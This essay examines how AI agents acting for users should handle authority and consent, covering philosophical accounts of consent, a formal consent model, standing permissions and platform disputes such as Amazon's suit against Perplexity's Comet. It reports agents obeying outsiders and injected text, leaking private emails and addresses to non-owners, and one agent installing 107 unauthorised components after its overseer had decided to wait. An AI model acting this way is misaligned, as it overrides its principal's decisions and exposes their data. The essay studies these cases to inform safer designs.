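A small pilot on another benchmark, AgentDojo, suggests the same. Lia and Dipta ran three models four times on each of ten tasks, for 40 runs per model. Gemini 3.8 Flash carried out the unauthorised request in 34 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 24 each. Only Luna followed injected text, in seven runs.

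### Agents outside the simulator

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents real email accounts, a shared chat server and broad control over their own machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. Each agent had an owner, the person who set it up and could change or revoke its permissions. Anyone else who talked to it was a non-owner.

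In the case study on non-owners, two agents named Mira and Doug did most of what a researcher who did not own them asked. They ran commands, listed and transferred files, and did other work that did not serve their owner's interests. A third agent, Ash, gave a non-owner a file with the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. It later gave him the contents of nine unrelated emails.

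The agents did refuse some requests. Doug became suspicious of a non-owner's request to meet its owner and declined it, but disclosed the owner's private email address during the exchange. Agents also refused to hand over their configuration files. In another case, an agent declined to give out a Social Security number and then passed on the whole email that contained it. Shapira and colleagues observe that the agents mostly complied when a request did not look harmful.

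The study looked for failures and did not try to estimate how often they occur, so it cannot confirm BACKDROP's percentages. It does show the same behaviour in agents that had not been forbidden to consult their owners.

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a case in which an agent did something nobody had asked it to do. A university laboratory used six AI agents in its daily work. The main agent had a standing instruction to "ask first" about anything it was uncertain of, and another that read "Be resourceful before asking." Nothing determined which instruction took priority, and no rule covered installing software.

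The main agent recommended that the laboratory install a developer tool immediately. An oversight agent objected, and the head of the laboratory decided to wait. The oversight agent relayed this decision to the main agent, which acknowledged it. Six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion, then asked for the day's insights. The main agent presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. The head answered "continué", meaning that it should keep talking. The main agent took this as approval and started installing the tool.

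Within about twelve minutes, the agent had installed 107 unauthorised components and overwritten the register of its 17 existing skills. It had also tried to run a command that needed administrator rights, but the system blocked it. The agent stopped when the head told it to. The oversight agent found part of the damage the next day, but the full extent became clear only in a later forensic review.

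Cuadros and Maiga do not claim that the thread caused this. They concede that "continué" was ambiguous in context, and the agent already favoured the tool and had conflicting instructions. They call ordinary content that precedes an unauthorised act "ambient persuasion", and they treat the label as provisional. That caution seems right, since they had one incident and no comparison.

The incident also shows why an agent should not ignore everyone except its principal. The oversight agent had no authority of its own over the laboratory's software, but it truthfully reported what the head had decided. Treating its message as information about what the principal wanted would have led to the right result.

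### Whether a person would have done the same

One objection is that people act on requests from their boss's colleagues and relatives every day, and usually nobody minds. If Ben's sister asks a human assistant when the flight lands so that she can collect the two travellers, the assistant will probably tell her, even though Alice never explicitly authorised that message. If the sister adds that she can only come before noon, he may also choose a morning flight over an evening one at the same price.

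Implied authority covers both acts, since they serve the purpose of Alice's instruction, cost her nothing and contradict nothing she said. The authority still comes from Alice, and her sister-in-law has only supplied a fact that helps the assistant work out what it covers. The sister-in-law's request for Saturday is different because Alice named another date. The assistant would need further authority from Alice to act on it, for example if she had told him that her sister-in-law was organising the trip and that he should follow her lead on dates.

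Some acts that BACKDROP counts as failures look defensible by this standard. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants to refund a friend who overpaid for dinner, and the friend's payment note asks for any refund to go to the friend's sister. People can normally say where money owed to them should go, so a human assistant might well agree. But a sudden change of account is also a common sign of fraud, and a careful assistant would call the friend first.

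BACKDROP's set-up also made compliance more tempting. In most scenarios the instruction ended with a sentence such as "I may have emails about this", which a person could take as an invitation to act on what the emails said. The ban on asking also ruled out what most people would do. The experiment had no human participants, so nobody knows how people would have done under the same rules. The 42.2% therefore measures how often outsiders' requests led agents to depart from a strict instruction, and some of those departures would be forgivable in a person.

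But good judgement about implied authority does not easily explain the results. A person who relies on what the boss would presumably want becomes more careful when the request involves money or a password, and these agents did not become more careful.

An agent could often tell the difference in practice. It can see that Saturday contradicts Alice's instruction, it can look up whether a change is refundable, and it may have a record of earlier arrangements with the sister. But it usually doesn't know what Alice and her family have said to each other aloud. When that might matter, the agent has to ask the right person. In another case from Shapira and colleagues, a non-owner named Natalie wanted Ash to delete an email containing a secret of hers. Ash could not delete individual messages, so it proposed resetting its entire email set-up, which its owner had taken great trouble to install.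 It asked for confirmation before going ahead, but from Natalie rather than its owner.

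## Consent: what it does and when it is valid

Suppose Alice's agent asks the right person this time, Ben, whether it may move his booking by two days. If Ben consents, the agent no longer wrongs him by moving it, even though it sends the airline the same request it would have sent without his consent.

### A power over other people's duties

Consent changes what people owe one another, and philosophers call the ability to make such changes a normative power. Renzo's *Defective Normative Powers* (2022) gives the example of someone who asks to borrow a car to catch a flight. Other people have a duty not to take the car. By consenting, the owner waives her right against the borrower and releases that one person from the duty. Singh observes that consent is the difference between borrowing and stealing. Hurd's *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996) calls such powers seemingly magical, because a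 nod can allow someone else to do what they otherwise may not. Larry Alexander published a companion article under the same title.

Renzo points out that taking the car with the owner's consent may still be wrong overall, for instance if the trip is unimportant and the owner's family needs the car. Ben's consent likewise settles only what the agent owes to Ben. *The Normative Force of Consent* (Hurd, 2018) describes a disagreement about what consent changes even between the person who gives it and the person who receives it. On some accounts it removes the wrong, and on others it only stops the person who consented from complaining later about an act that may still be a serious wrong. An agent needs to know beforehand whether it may act, so the first kind of account is more useful for delegation.

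Consent is also different from authority, although a person can give both in one message. Ben might let the agent read his calendar without letting it accept invitations in his name.

### A state of mind, a communication, or both

Philosophers disagree about what Ben has to do in order to consent.

On the mental account, consent is complete once a person has made the decision in her own mind, and telling others only informs them of it. Hurd took the decision to be an intention that the other person do the act. But Manson (2016) points out in *Permissive Consent* that people often consent reluctantly, and it is odd to speak of intending what somebody else does. Alexander holds that a person consents by mentally waiving her right to object. Defenders compare this with abandoning property. If someone leaves a bag at an airport and decides not to go back for it, a stranger who then takes it does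 not wrong her, even though she told nobody. Manson thinks the comparison is weak, because abandoning a bag gives up a right in general, whereas consent permits a particular person to do a particular thing.

Manson's case of the two suitors is harder for this account. A woman has privately decided to let a man kiss her hand. She notices a richer suitor watching, so she says "No, you may not", and the first man kisses her hand anyway. On the mental account he does not wrong her, although he is to blame for acting without any reason to think she agreed. Manson replies that going against an explicit refusal does wrong her. This seems right, because an agent that overrode Ben's "no" after inferring that he didn't really mind would leave him no way to refuse.

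On the communicative account, a person consents by expressing consent. Renzo rejects the version that requires the other person to understand the message, because someone whose email giving permission ends up in a spam filter would then have failed to consent through no fault of her own. He also rejects a weaker version that requires only an attempt to communicate. In his example, a father watches on a security camera as his estranged son takes money from his car, and decides to allow it so that his son will not be a thief. Renzo counts this as consent, though he concedes that not everyone will agree. Singh objects that the communicative account does not explain mistakes. If Ben types "yes" in the wrong chat, he has expressed agreement to a change he never considered.

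The hybrid account requires both the decision and its expression. It gives the right answer for the suitor and the wrong chat, but it has trouble with another of Manson's cases. A woman has bought a motorcycle she believes is broken. To please her boss, she tells him he can ride it, though she would refuse if she thought it worked. It does work, and he rides it. She never waived her objection in her own mind, so he lacked her consent on both the hybrid and mental accounts. Manson finds it hard to see how the boss wronged her, since she freely told him he could ride it.

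Manson himself holds that consent is an overt act, performed so that others will recognise it as changing what they may do. Renzo proposes a middle position, in which full consent requires the consenter to have the right state of mind and the receiver to be sensitive to it. Without that sensitivity the consent is "defective", and the receiver may still owe an apology or an explanation.

An agent can apply only the communicative test directly, because it can read Ben's messages but not his thoughts. This limit matters less than the philosophical dispute suggests, because the agent can require an expressed yes and treat it as evidence of Ben's decision, though other evidence may outweigh it. If Ben's answer never arrives, the agent should ask again. If he replies "yes, see you at the gym", it should check which question he was answering. The agent may still wrong Ben by relying on a mistaken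 yes that gave no sign of the mistake. Alexander would call this wrongdoing without culpability, because the agent had reason to believe it had consent.

### When a yes counts

Someone can say yes without giving valid consent. Consent is usually considered valid when the person is capable of deciding, has the relevant information, and decides voluntarily. Whether the decision is voluntary depends on whether the person could have refused.

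How much information a person needs is disputed. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defends a minimal requirement. The person must understand that she is giving consent, how to exercise her right to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. For the last of these, she and the receiver must share an understanding of what the receiver may now do. On this view, Ben and the agent would have to mean the same flight, but Ben would not need to know the airline's fare rules.

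Singh sets a higher standard, with a longer list of criteria. He groups them using the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people can challenge anything a speaker communicates by asking whether it is true (objective validity), whether the speaker has the appropriate beliefs and intentions (subjective validity), or whether it is justified in its social context (practical validity).

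| Validity | Criterion | What it requires | What Alice's agent could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Visibility | The consent is an observable communication | Ben's message |
| Objective | Free will | Nobody coerces the person | Only signs, such as a threat in the same thread |
| Objective | Truth | The person's beliefs are true and complete | Whether its own messages were accurate, but not what Ben believes |
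| Subjective | Capacity | The person is mentally fit | Very little |
| Subjective | Cognition | The person has the relevant beliefs and intentions | Part of it, if it asks Ben to restate the change |
| Subjective | Attention | The person is using their mental faculties | Weak signs, such as a reply within two seconds |
| Practical | Statutes | The person meets legal criteria, such as age | A verified record, if there is one |
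| Practical | Power | The receiver does not subjugate the person | Occasionally a clue, for instance that Alice employs Ben |
| Practical | Honesty | The receiver does not mislead the person | Its own messages, but not what Alice told Ben by phone |

The last column is an estimate for this case. Singh says only that software cannot measure some of the criteria with a sensor or ask about them directly, and would need an extended conversation with the person to assess them. He is inconsistent about truth, treating it as objective in his summary of the paper and as subjective in the main text.

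Visibility is the only criterion the agent can reliably confirm from its own records. A database entry of "consent: yes" shows that someone pressed a button or sent a message, but not whether most of the other criteria were met. The agent can do more about honesty and truth than about the rest, because it writes the question Ben answers. It can state the date and the fee, and say that nobody can recover the old seats.

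Some of these criteria are legal requirements. India's data protection act, as summarised in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous. The person must give it by a clear affirmative action, so silence does not count. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

### A formal model

An agent that handles consent needs a way to represent it. *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) offers one of the most detailed proposals. It starts from the idea that social and legal norms protect what belongs to each person, including their body, goods and knowledge. It treats consent as an action that removes the consequences of infringing such a norm, for a stated purpose and under stated conditions.

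They set four requirements for a model of consent.

- **Behavioural necessity and sufficiency:** an action creates the consent, whatever the giver privately thinks.
- **Uniqueness:** consent is tied to a specific receiver, action, goal and set of norms, and changing any of these makes it a new consent.
- **Feasibility:** the receiver must be able to reach the stated goal under the agreed norms. Permission to ride a motorcycle that the owner knows is broken fails this requirement.
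- **Temporality:** consent does not fade as time passes. A parent who lets a child drive the car and then goes to sleep is still consenting.

Apeiron and colleagues say they follow the hybrid account, but their first requirement makes the action sufficient, so in practice the model applies a communicative test.

The model represents each consent as a "consent instance" with five parts:

⟨G, R, N, g, t⟩

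G is the giver, R is the receiver, N is the set of norms they have agreed on, g is the receiver's stated goal, and t is the action that needs consent. The action is a pair ⟨p, r⟩, where p is what becomes true once the receiver has done the action and r is the resource it affects.

When a receiver R asks a giver G for consent, the set of norms N must contain at least an authorisation and a commitment. The authorisation, ⟨G, R, c, ⟨p, r⟩⟩, lets R do the action while condition c holds, which is when its start condition is true and its expiry condition is false. The commitment, ⟨R, G, p, g⟩, requires R, if it does the action, to achieve the goal it gave as its reason. The parties can add further norms. For example, someone who lends a car for a house move might forbid the borrower to park it on a particular street.

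Apeiron and colleagues test the model on an early Facebook feature that suggested whom to tag in photos. The user permits Facebook to scan a photo, and Facebook commits to suggesting a tag. Facebook also allegedly stored biometric data from people's faces. The user never authorised this, so the legal ban on it still applied and the storage was a violation.

Each consent instance is in one of seven states, and it cannot leave any of the last five in the table.

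| State | When a consent instance is in it |
|---|---|
| Negotiating | The parties are still settling the norms |
| Active | They have agreed, and the norms apply |
| Deferred | They could not agree |
| Unrealised | The authorisation expired before the receiver acted |
| Renegotiate | One party withdrew or asked for different norms |
| Honoured | The parties kept all the norms and the receiver achieved the goal |
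| Violated | Someone broke at least one norm |

### Ben's consent, encoded

Suppose the agent asks Ben whether it may move his ticket so that he and Alice can still travel together. Ben answers, "Fine, if the fee is no more than 180 euros. If you haven't done it by six, leave my seat alone." The instance becomes active with these norms:

Authorisation: ⟨Ben, Agent, FeeWithin180 ∧ ¬PastSix, ⟨BenMoved, BenTicket⟩⟩

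Commitment: ⟨Agent, Ben, BenMoved, TravelTogether⟩

At half past four, the agent opens the airline's page and finds that the fee has risen to 230 euros, so the start condition is false. The instance stays active, but the agent may not move the ticket, and doing so would put the instance in the violated state. If the fee falls to 180 euros before six, the agent can move the ticket without asking again. Otherwise, the authorisation expires and the instance ends as unrealised.

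A designer could also have made the price limit part of the expiry condition. A fee of 230 euros would then end the consent for good, even if the fee later fell. Ben's words fit the first version better, but they don't rule out the second. Anyone who writes his consent down formally has to decide whether it resumes when the fee falls, a question he probably never considered.

The agent could also ask Ben to accept 230 euros. If he does, the uniqueness requirement makes this a new consent with a new limit, and the old instance ends in the renegotiate state.

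At five, Ben writes, "Sorry, something has come up at work and I can't move after all." The instance goes to renegotiate, the authorisation disappears, and the ordinary ban on changing someone else's ticket applies again. His earlier doubts made no difference because only a stated withdrawal counts in the model. If his message arrives after the agent has moved both tickets, the instance is already honoured and the message changes nothing. Because the change is irreversible, Ben can withdraw only between his yes and the payment, so the agent should check for new messages from him just before it pays.

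The encoding also shows a gap in the model, which counts the commitment as broken whenever the ticket has moved and the goal is not yet true. If the agent moves Ben's ticket first and Alice's a few seconds later, a check between the two steps would record a permanent violation. Adding a deadline to the commitment would fix this.

The model also requires each resource to have a single owner. Ben's ticket meets this requirement, but the booking he shares with Alice does not, and Apeiron and colleagues leave group ownership to future work. The consent instance doesn't record whether Ben agreed freely or was well informed, so consent that Alice bullied him into giving would also count as active. Apeiron and colleagues have not yet built the model into a real system or tested it with users.

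### Consent across many steps

Ben consented to one act. More often, people give an agent a task and the agent works out the acts itself. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a March 2026 meeting in Valencia where thirty experts discussed the risks of AI agents. In one example, a user tells an agent to book a restaurant. The agent gives her address to the first restaurant, and the booking fails. It then tries a second one, which she might have preferred all along, but the first restaurant still has her address.

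The user agreed to a dinner reservation and perhaps, by implication, to sharing her address with the restaurant that took the booking. She may not have agreed to share it with every restaurant the agent might try. The model of Apeiron and colleagues handles this case badly because none of its seven states covers an authorised act whose purpose fails through nobody's fault. If the commitment was to secure a table once the agent had shared the address, the failed booking counts as a violation, even if the agent did nothing careless. "Unrealised" doesn't fit either, because the agent did share the address.

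An agent can avoid much of this harm by changing the order of its steps. It could ask whether a table is free before it gives an address, and leave the address out if the restaurant doesn't need it. It cannot always do this, because some services require personal details before they answer.

Consent also becomes harder to withdraw when a task has many steps. Jenkins and colleagues note that when a user revokes consent partway through a task, another agent may carry on as if the consent still held, and services further along may already have stored the data. According to *Delegation Rights* (2026), which discusses users who authorise software to act in their accounts, effective revocation should invalidate active credentials, stop pending automated steps and, where the relevant duties exist, trigger data deletion. Ben's message at five would have to reach any helper program to which the agent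 had already passed the payment.

A service can also change its terms, and *Anumati* (2026) addresses agents that keep using a service under the old ones. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most US states have adopted, an electronic agent can form a contract that binds the person it acts for, even if that person doesn't know about the contract. If Alice's agent accepted the airline's terms in March and the airline changed them in June, Alice may be bound by rules that neither she nor her agent has looked at.

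### One yes for each act, or one for many

Specific consent covers a single act. Standing consent covers a class of acts in advance, as when Ben tells Alice she can rearrange their joint travel whenever she likes.

Specific consent stays close to what the person actually considered. *Delegation Rights* favours it for this reason and says users should be able to authorise one task without authorising another. The Indian act also generally requires fresh consent for a new purpose. The drawback is that users are interrupted more often. Jenkins and colleagues expect that asking about everything would work as badly as cookie banners, which led people to agree out of habit rather than give informed consent.

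Standing consent avoids repeated prompts but can cover acts the person never imagined. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose agent is answering a product inquiry. When the agent asks to search her files for pricing data, she clicks "Always Allow" because she is tired of prompts. Later the agent uses the same tool to search her whole home directory, finds sensitive files, and emails them out with another tool she has approved. Neither action triggers a new prompt, because the system recorded her consent to the tools but not the purposes she approved them for.

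The uniqueness requirement ties consent to a specific action but doesn't determine how narrowly that action is described. A designer can describe it as "move Ben to Saturday's 9:40 flight" or as "change Ben's travel".

Li and colleagues propose a compromise in a system called ConLeash. When the agent tries to search a folder, the user can allow searches of that folder only. The system describes each act by where its data comes from, where the data goes, how sensitive it is and what the act changes. It allows later acts within the limits the user has already accepted and asks again about any others. Users can also set bans that no later approval overrides.

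On a benchmark built by Li and colleagues, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless acts through without asking and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond the user's consent. On 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such acts. In a separate study, 16 users chose "Always Allow" 3.5 times as often when it came with limits as when it covered a whole tool. They seem to have been willing to give standing consent once they could see its limits.

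A larger experiment had less encouraging results. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, were unnecessary for the assigned tasks. One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a language model decided which actions to show the participant. A third group first wrote a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

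The group with standing rules blocked the fewest of the seven extra actions, about 40%, compared with 60% in the group that approved everything and 54% in the group with the model. The difference from the model group was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but they did not reliably save time, because participants had to write them first.

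Participants had mostly left decisions until they were prompted, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "allow" for only 10. Of the 148 extra actions that went through, they had approved 133 when prompted. They approved 67% of the extra actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. The reason is unclear from Yan's data. Having written rules may have made people feel that any action they were asked about was already fairly safe, but nobody has tested this.

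Some of the 133 approvals may have been valid consent. Yan counts an action as excessive if the assigned task did not require it, but a user can still decide that she wants a lounge pass, and her approval then extends what the agent may do. On Yan's measure, outcomes under standing rules matched what people had said beforehand that they wanted about as well as outcomes in the group with the model did. The experiment was a scripted simulation with no real money or messages at stake, which may have made approval easier.

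Commercial products don't yet help people much with this choice. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. According to Yan's summary of the findings, users often have to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on an automated reviewer whose reasons they cannot see.

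Jenkins and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn what a user wants and ask only when it departs from the expected course. For highly sensitive decisions, it could require the user to prove who she is instead of clicking "yes". They regard when to ask as an open question. A reasonable starting point is to consider how much harm a mistaken yes would do and whether anyone could reverse the act. Ben could sensibly give standing consent to a different seat on the same flight. A new travel date affects his working week and nobody can undo it, so the agent should ask him about the specific date and fee, even if he once told Alice she could handle the travel.

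## Whose consent an action needs

Ben has a say over his own ticket, but moving the flight also affects other people. If Alice takes the last seat on the new date, a stranger who wanted it has to travel another day, and Ben's sister may need an afternoon off work to reach the airport. The agent needs a way to tell which of these people it has to ask.

### Everyone who stands to lose

Singh gives the broadest answer. Ideally, he writes, anyone whom an action affects adversely, or might affect adversely, must consent to it. He doesn't set this out as a formal argument, but his paper suggests one:

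1. Acting responsibly means pursuing one's own values without violating the values and preferences of others.
2. An act that affects someone adversely violates their values or preferences.
3. Consent makes legitimate an act that would otherwise wrong the person.
4. So a responsible agent obtains the consent of everyone its act affects adversely.

Premise 2 is the weak step. If an agent offers 50 euros for a used bicycle and outbids someone who offered 45, that person is worse off and would have said no if the agent had asked. A customer who gets a reminder about an overdue invoice would also rather not have received one. The principle gives both of them a veto, but hardly anyone thinks they should have one.

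The last seat is a stranger case because Alice and the rival traveller each need the other's consent. If both refuse, neither may book and the seat stays empty. The words "or might affect" make the problem worse, since the agent cannot know who else was looking at that flight.

Singh wrote "ideally" and mentions situations where consent is not needed, so he probably wouldn't defend these results. His principle works better as a list of people to consider. An agent about to post a group photo, for example, would use it to consider the friends in the picture.

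### Everyone whose rights are at stake

Under a narrower rule, an agent needs someone's consent only if the act uses or infringes what is theirs by right, such as their body, belongings, accounts or private information. Singh comes close to this rule when he says that consent legitimises acts that might infringe another party's "autonomy or authority".

The narrower rule handles the three cases well. The outbid buyer had no right to the bicycle, and the rival traveller had no claim to a seat he hadn't booked. The debtor owes the money, so the creditor may ask for it, although calling him at three in the morning or writing to his employer could infringe his other rights. Ben is different because the airline has already promised him a seat on a particular flight. His sister has an interest in the date but no right to it. Alice's agent should tell the sister about the change if Alice agrees,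 but it doesn't need the sister's permission.

But an agent can apply the rule only with some account of who has a right to what. Whether a friend in the background of a photo has a right over her image depends on the country and the purpose, and people disagree about it. Law and custom settle most such questions, and an agent can ask when they don't.

Unwanted messages are a harder case because an email takes up some of the recipient's attention, which is presumably theirs. But a strict ban on writing without consent would be impossible to follow, since the request for consent is itself a message. It seems better to say that people who publish an address give general permission to write to it, which they can withdraw. EU law generally requires prior consent for marketing emails to individuals, while US law lets businesses send them until the recipient opts out.

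Courts have sometimes given computers more protection than the people who use them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* describes a 2003 case in which Intel sued a man named Hamidi for sending mass emails to its employees. The California Supreme Court rejected the trespass claim because the emails had not damaged or impaired Intel's servers. This tolerance was easier to accept when a person had to write the emails, but an agent can write thousands of polite, individual messages at almost no cost.

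The narrower rule also helps little when an act spreads small harms over many people. Suppose Alice's agent reserves tables at six restaurants for Friday and cancels five of them an hour before dinner. Other diners lose a chance of a table, but none of them had a right to one. If thousands of agents do the same, booking a table anywhere becomes difficult. Web traffic adds up similarly. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court stopped a company's automated program that generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. One personal agent would never come near that figure, but an assistant with many users might.

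When a harm is spread thinly across many people, nobody could collect consent from all of them, and a single refusal would block the action. Deposits, limits on requests and cancellation fees are better tools. Until those are in place, an agent may still have good reason not to hold six tables, even if it needs nobody's consent to do so.

### Critch on boundaries

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, offers a way to identify what belongs to someone without starting from the law. In *«Boundaries»*, a series of essays he began in 2022, he argues that utility theory describes agents by their preferences and leaves out the boundary between an agent's inside and its outside, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin or a country's border.

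In Critch's formal version, the boundary has a passive part, through which the world affects the inside, and an active part, through which the inside affects the world. A violation from outside is an influence that reaches the inside without passing through the boundary. Critch measures it by how much knowing the environment helps predict what the agent will be like or do next, for someone who already knows the present state of the agent and its boundary.

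On this account, a payment reminder respects the debtor's boundary because it arrives through a channel he keeps open for messages. Breaking into his email to see whether he has money would bypass that channel. Outbidding a buyer doesn't cross the buyer's boundary. The account is attractive for AI agents because other people's preferences are numerous and mostly hidden, while their boundaries are fairly stable, so an agent could respect a stranger without knowing much about him.

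But Ben's seat is his because of a contract, not because it is physically part of him, so an agent has to consult the law to draw his boundary correctly. A lie enters through the ears like any other sentence, yet it can wrong the listener. Small harms such as exhaust fumes cross everyone's skin, and if every crossing required permission, the universal veto would return. Boundaries are probably most useful as evidence of where rights lie, and that evidence is strongest for bodies, homes and accounts.

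### Third parties in agency law and computer science

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, argue that computer science has "under-theorized" both loyalty and third parties, which are central to agency law. The standard model in computer science has two parties, an agent and the programmer or user who gives it an objective. Agency law has a third, the person the agent deals with.

In their example of disloyalty, a user wants to buy something for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets what she asked for within her budget and never learns of the lower price. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty, but it doesn't obviously violate the criteria AI developers usually train models to meet, which are to be helpful, honest and harmless.

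The legal rules on third parties, such as sellers, depend on what the third party knows. If a human agent discloses whom he represents and has authority to make the deal, the contract is between the principal and the seller. If he conceals the principal, the seller can hold the agent to the contract. He is also liable if the seller suffers a loss because the agent exceeded his authority. These rules let strangers trade through agents without investigating the agents first.

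Sellers have no such remedy against a program, so they have more reason to know whom it acts for. Riedl and Desai describe bots that reserve restaurant tables and resell the reservations. A restaurant may want to refuse these bots but accept an agent that represents a real customer, and it can only tell them apart if the agent discloses its principal. Riedl and Desai therefore want developers to train agents to disclose their principals as part of being honest. They expect existing payment systems to handle much of the remaining risk, since sellers already check that a buyer can pay and banks can often reverse a mistaken purchase.

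Their criticism fits the textbook model and the usual training of language models better than it fits computer science as a whole, because research on multi-agent systems, including Singh's, does consider people other than the user. The third party in Riedl and Desai's account is someone the agent does business with. Ben isn't buying or selling anything, so disclosing Alice's name to the airline doesn't benefit him. Greater loyalty to Alice might even hurt him, because Riedl and Desai would limit loyalty only where an act breaks the law. An agent built to their specification would still need a rule about bystanders.

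### What can stand in for consent

Even when an act touches someone's rights, an agent can't always get an explicit yes.

People sometimes consent tacitly, through what they do. Tacit consent has a poor record in politics. Singh recounts that John Locke made government depend on each individual's consent, but then counted simply living in a country as tacit consent. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin objected that this makes consent meaningless, because people who never consented are governed exactly like those who did. She thought a government's legitimacy depends on its moral quality.

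Her objection suggests asking whether the person would have behaved differently if they had meant no. If Ben hears about the new date and sends his passport number for the new booking, he has tacitly agreed. If he doesn't answer an email, he may not have read it, and he could be silent whether or not he agreed. The same goes for a website notice that treats further browsing as acceptance.

Presumed consent is a guess about what someone would say if asked. Doctors rely on it when they treat an unconscious patient. The patient hasn't agreed to anything, so presumed consent is a justification for acting without consent, and it should cover as little as possible. Suppose the airline cancels Ben's flight while he is asleep, and only two seats are left on the next one. The agent can reasonably place a hold on a seat if the hold is free and lapses by itself. It would need much better evidence of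 what he wants before paying for an irreversible change. If a seat will still be available when he wakes up, the agent should wait.

Proxy consent comes from someone entitled to decide for another person, such as a parent, a court-appointed guardian or the holder of a power of attorney. Alice does not become Ben's proxy by sharing a booking with him. A proxy could also be software, since Singh expects agents to seek consent from other agents that act for their users. If Ben's agent answers "yes" to Alice's agent, the answer counts only if Ben has let his agent decide about his travel dates. Alice's agent should look for evidence of that from Ben himself, because his agent cannot gain authority over his ticket by claiming to have it.

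A group can bind its members by a procedure they accepted beforehand. If five friends rent a holiday house and agree to decide by majority, three of them can choose a different arrival day, and the other two have no grounds to complain about being overruled. The vote covers only what the friends share, so it doesn't authorize changing anyone's flight. An agent reading their group chat should not treat three replies of "sounds good" as a majority vote when the other two friends haven't seen the messages.

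Some acts need no consent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent is only one of six grounds on which an organisation may process personal data. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and legitimate interests that the person's own interests do not outweigh. An employer's payroll agent can therefore report wages to the tax office without the employees' consent. Asking for it would be misleading, because the agent would report the wages even if they refused.

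If Alice collapses at home, her agent may give the ambulance service her address and a list of her medicines. An emergency justifies only what it makes necessary, so the agent may not send the list to her employer. Emergencies are easy to fake. If someone emails in the sister's name to say that Ben is in hospital and must fly home tonight, the agent should call Alice or Ben before it changes the booking.

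### When the agent clicks "I agree"

To buy the new ticket, Alice's agent has to tick a box accepting the airline's conditions, and it may also have to dismiss a cookie banner. Whether these clicks count as Alice's consent depends on which law applies.

In contract law, conditions that an agent accepts will usually bind its user. The US model law discussed in *Anumati* lets an electronic agent bind its user to a contract she knows nothing about. This fits contract law generally, where agreement depends on what the other side could reasonably conclude from a person's conduct, not on her private thoughts. Suppose Alice sends an agent to change her airline ticket. The airline sees her account accept its conditions and pay. If the airline only changes tickets for customers who accept its conditions, Alice's instruction also implies authority to accept the ordinary ones.

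Implied authority is harder to find for unusual terms. Singh mentions arbitration clauses, in which the parties give up a jury trial. Ticking a box might also sign Alice up for a paid membership that renews every year. The airline might be able to hold her to such a term even if the agent lacked authority to accept it, so the agent should stop and show it to her.

The agent should be compared with real customers, not with an imaginary one who reads everything. Singh describes the usual practice as "notice and choice", in which a company states what it will do with people's data and asks them to agree. He says it spread because it is easy to implement, and that people accept whatever terms they get because the terms are complex and not negotiable. An agent that read the conditions and pointed out the two strange ones would leave Alice better informed than most people who click "agree" themselves.

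The GDPR is stricter. It defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. An organisation that relies on consent must be able to show that the person gave it. If the agent clicks "Accept all" because that is the quickest way past the banner, the click isn't evidence of what Alice wants, and nobody has informed her.

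Suppose instead that she has told her agent to allow visitor statistics and refuse advertising. The click then carries out her choice, so it is a better candidate for consent. It is still doubtful whether such a general instruction is specific and informed enough for one website's purposes. The regulation dates from 2016 and does not mention agents that click for people. In any case, Alice's settings cannot supply Ben's consent to the use of his data.

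So the same agent may bind Alice to a contract but fail to give valid consent to tracking. The results differ because contract law protects a seller who relied on the agent's apparent authority, while data protection law protects the person whose data it is. An agent can avoid most of the problem by refusing optional tracking unless its user has chosen otherwise.

### When the user agrees and the website refuses

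Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, look at products and place orders. Amazon objects to this, although Comet's users want it. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Comet entered customers' accounts without identifying itself, so that Amazon could not distinguish it from a person.

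The narrower rule doesn't settle this dispute by itself. Amazon owns its servers, so anyone who uses them needs its permission. But Amazon has already permitted its customers to use them, and the parties disagree about whether that permission extends to a customer who uses an agent.

**The platforms' case.** Amazon restated its position in September 2026, when it blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that apps offering to buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions on whether to take part. She compared Muse to food delivery apps, which deal with restaurants, and online travel agencies, which deal with airlines. Amazon also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' credentials and bypasses the personalised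 parts of Amazon's pages. Meta has said that Muse cannot see people's passwords or payment methods, and it declined Amazon's request to remove Amazon's store from the assistant.

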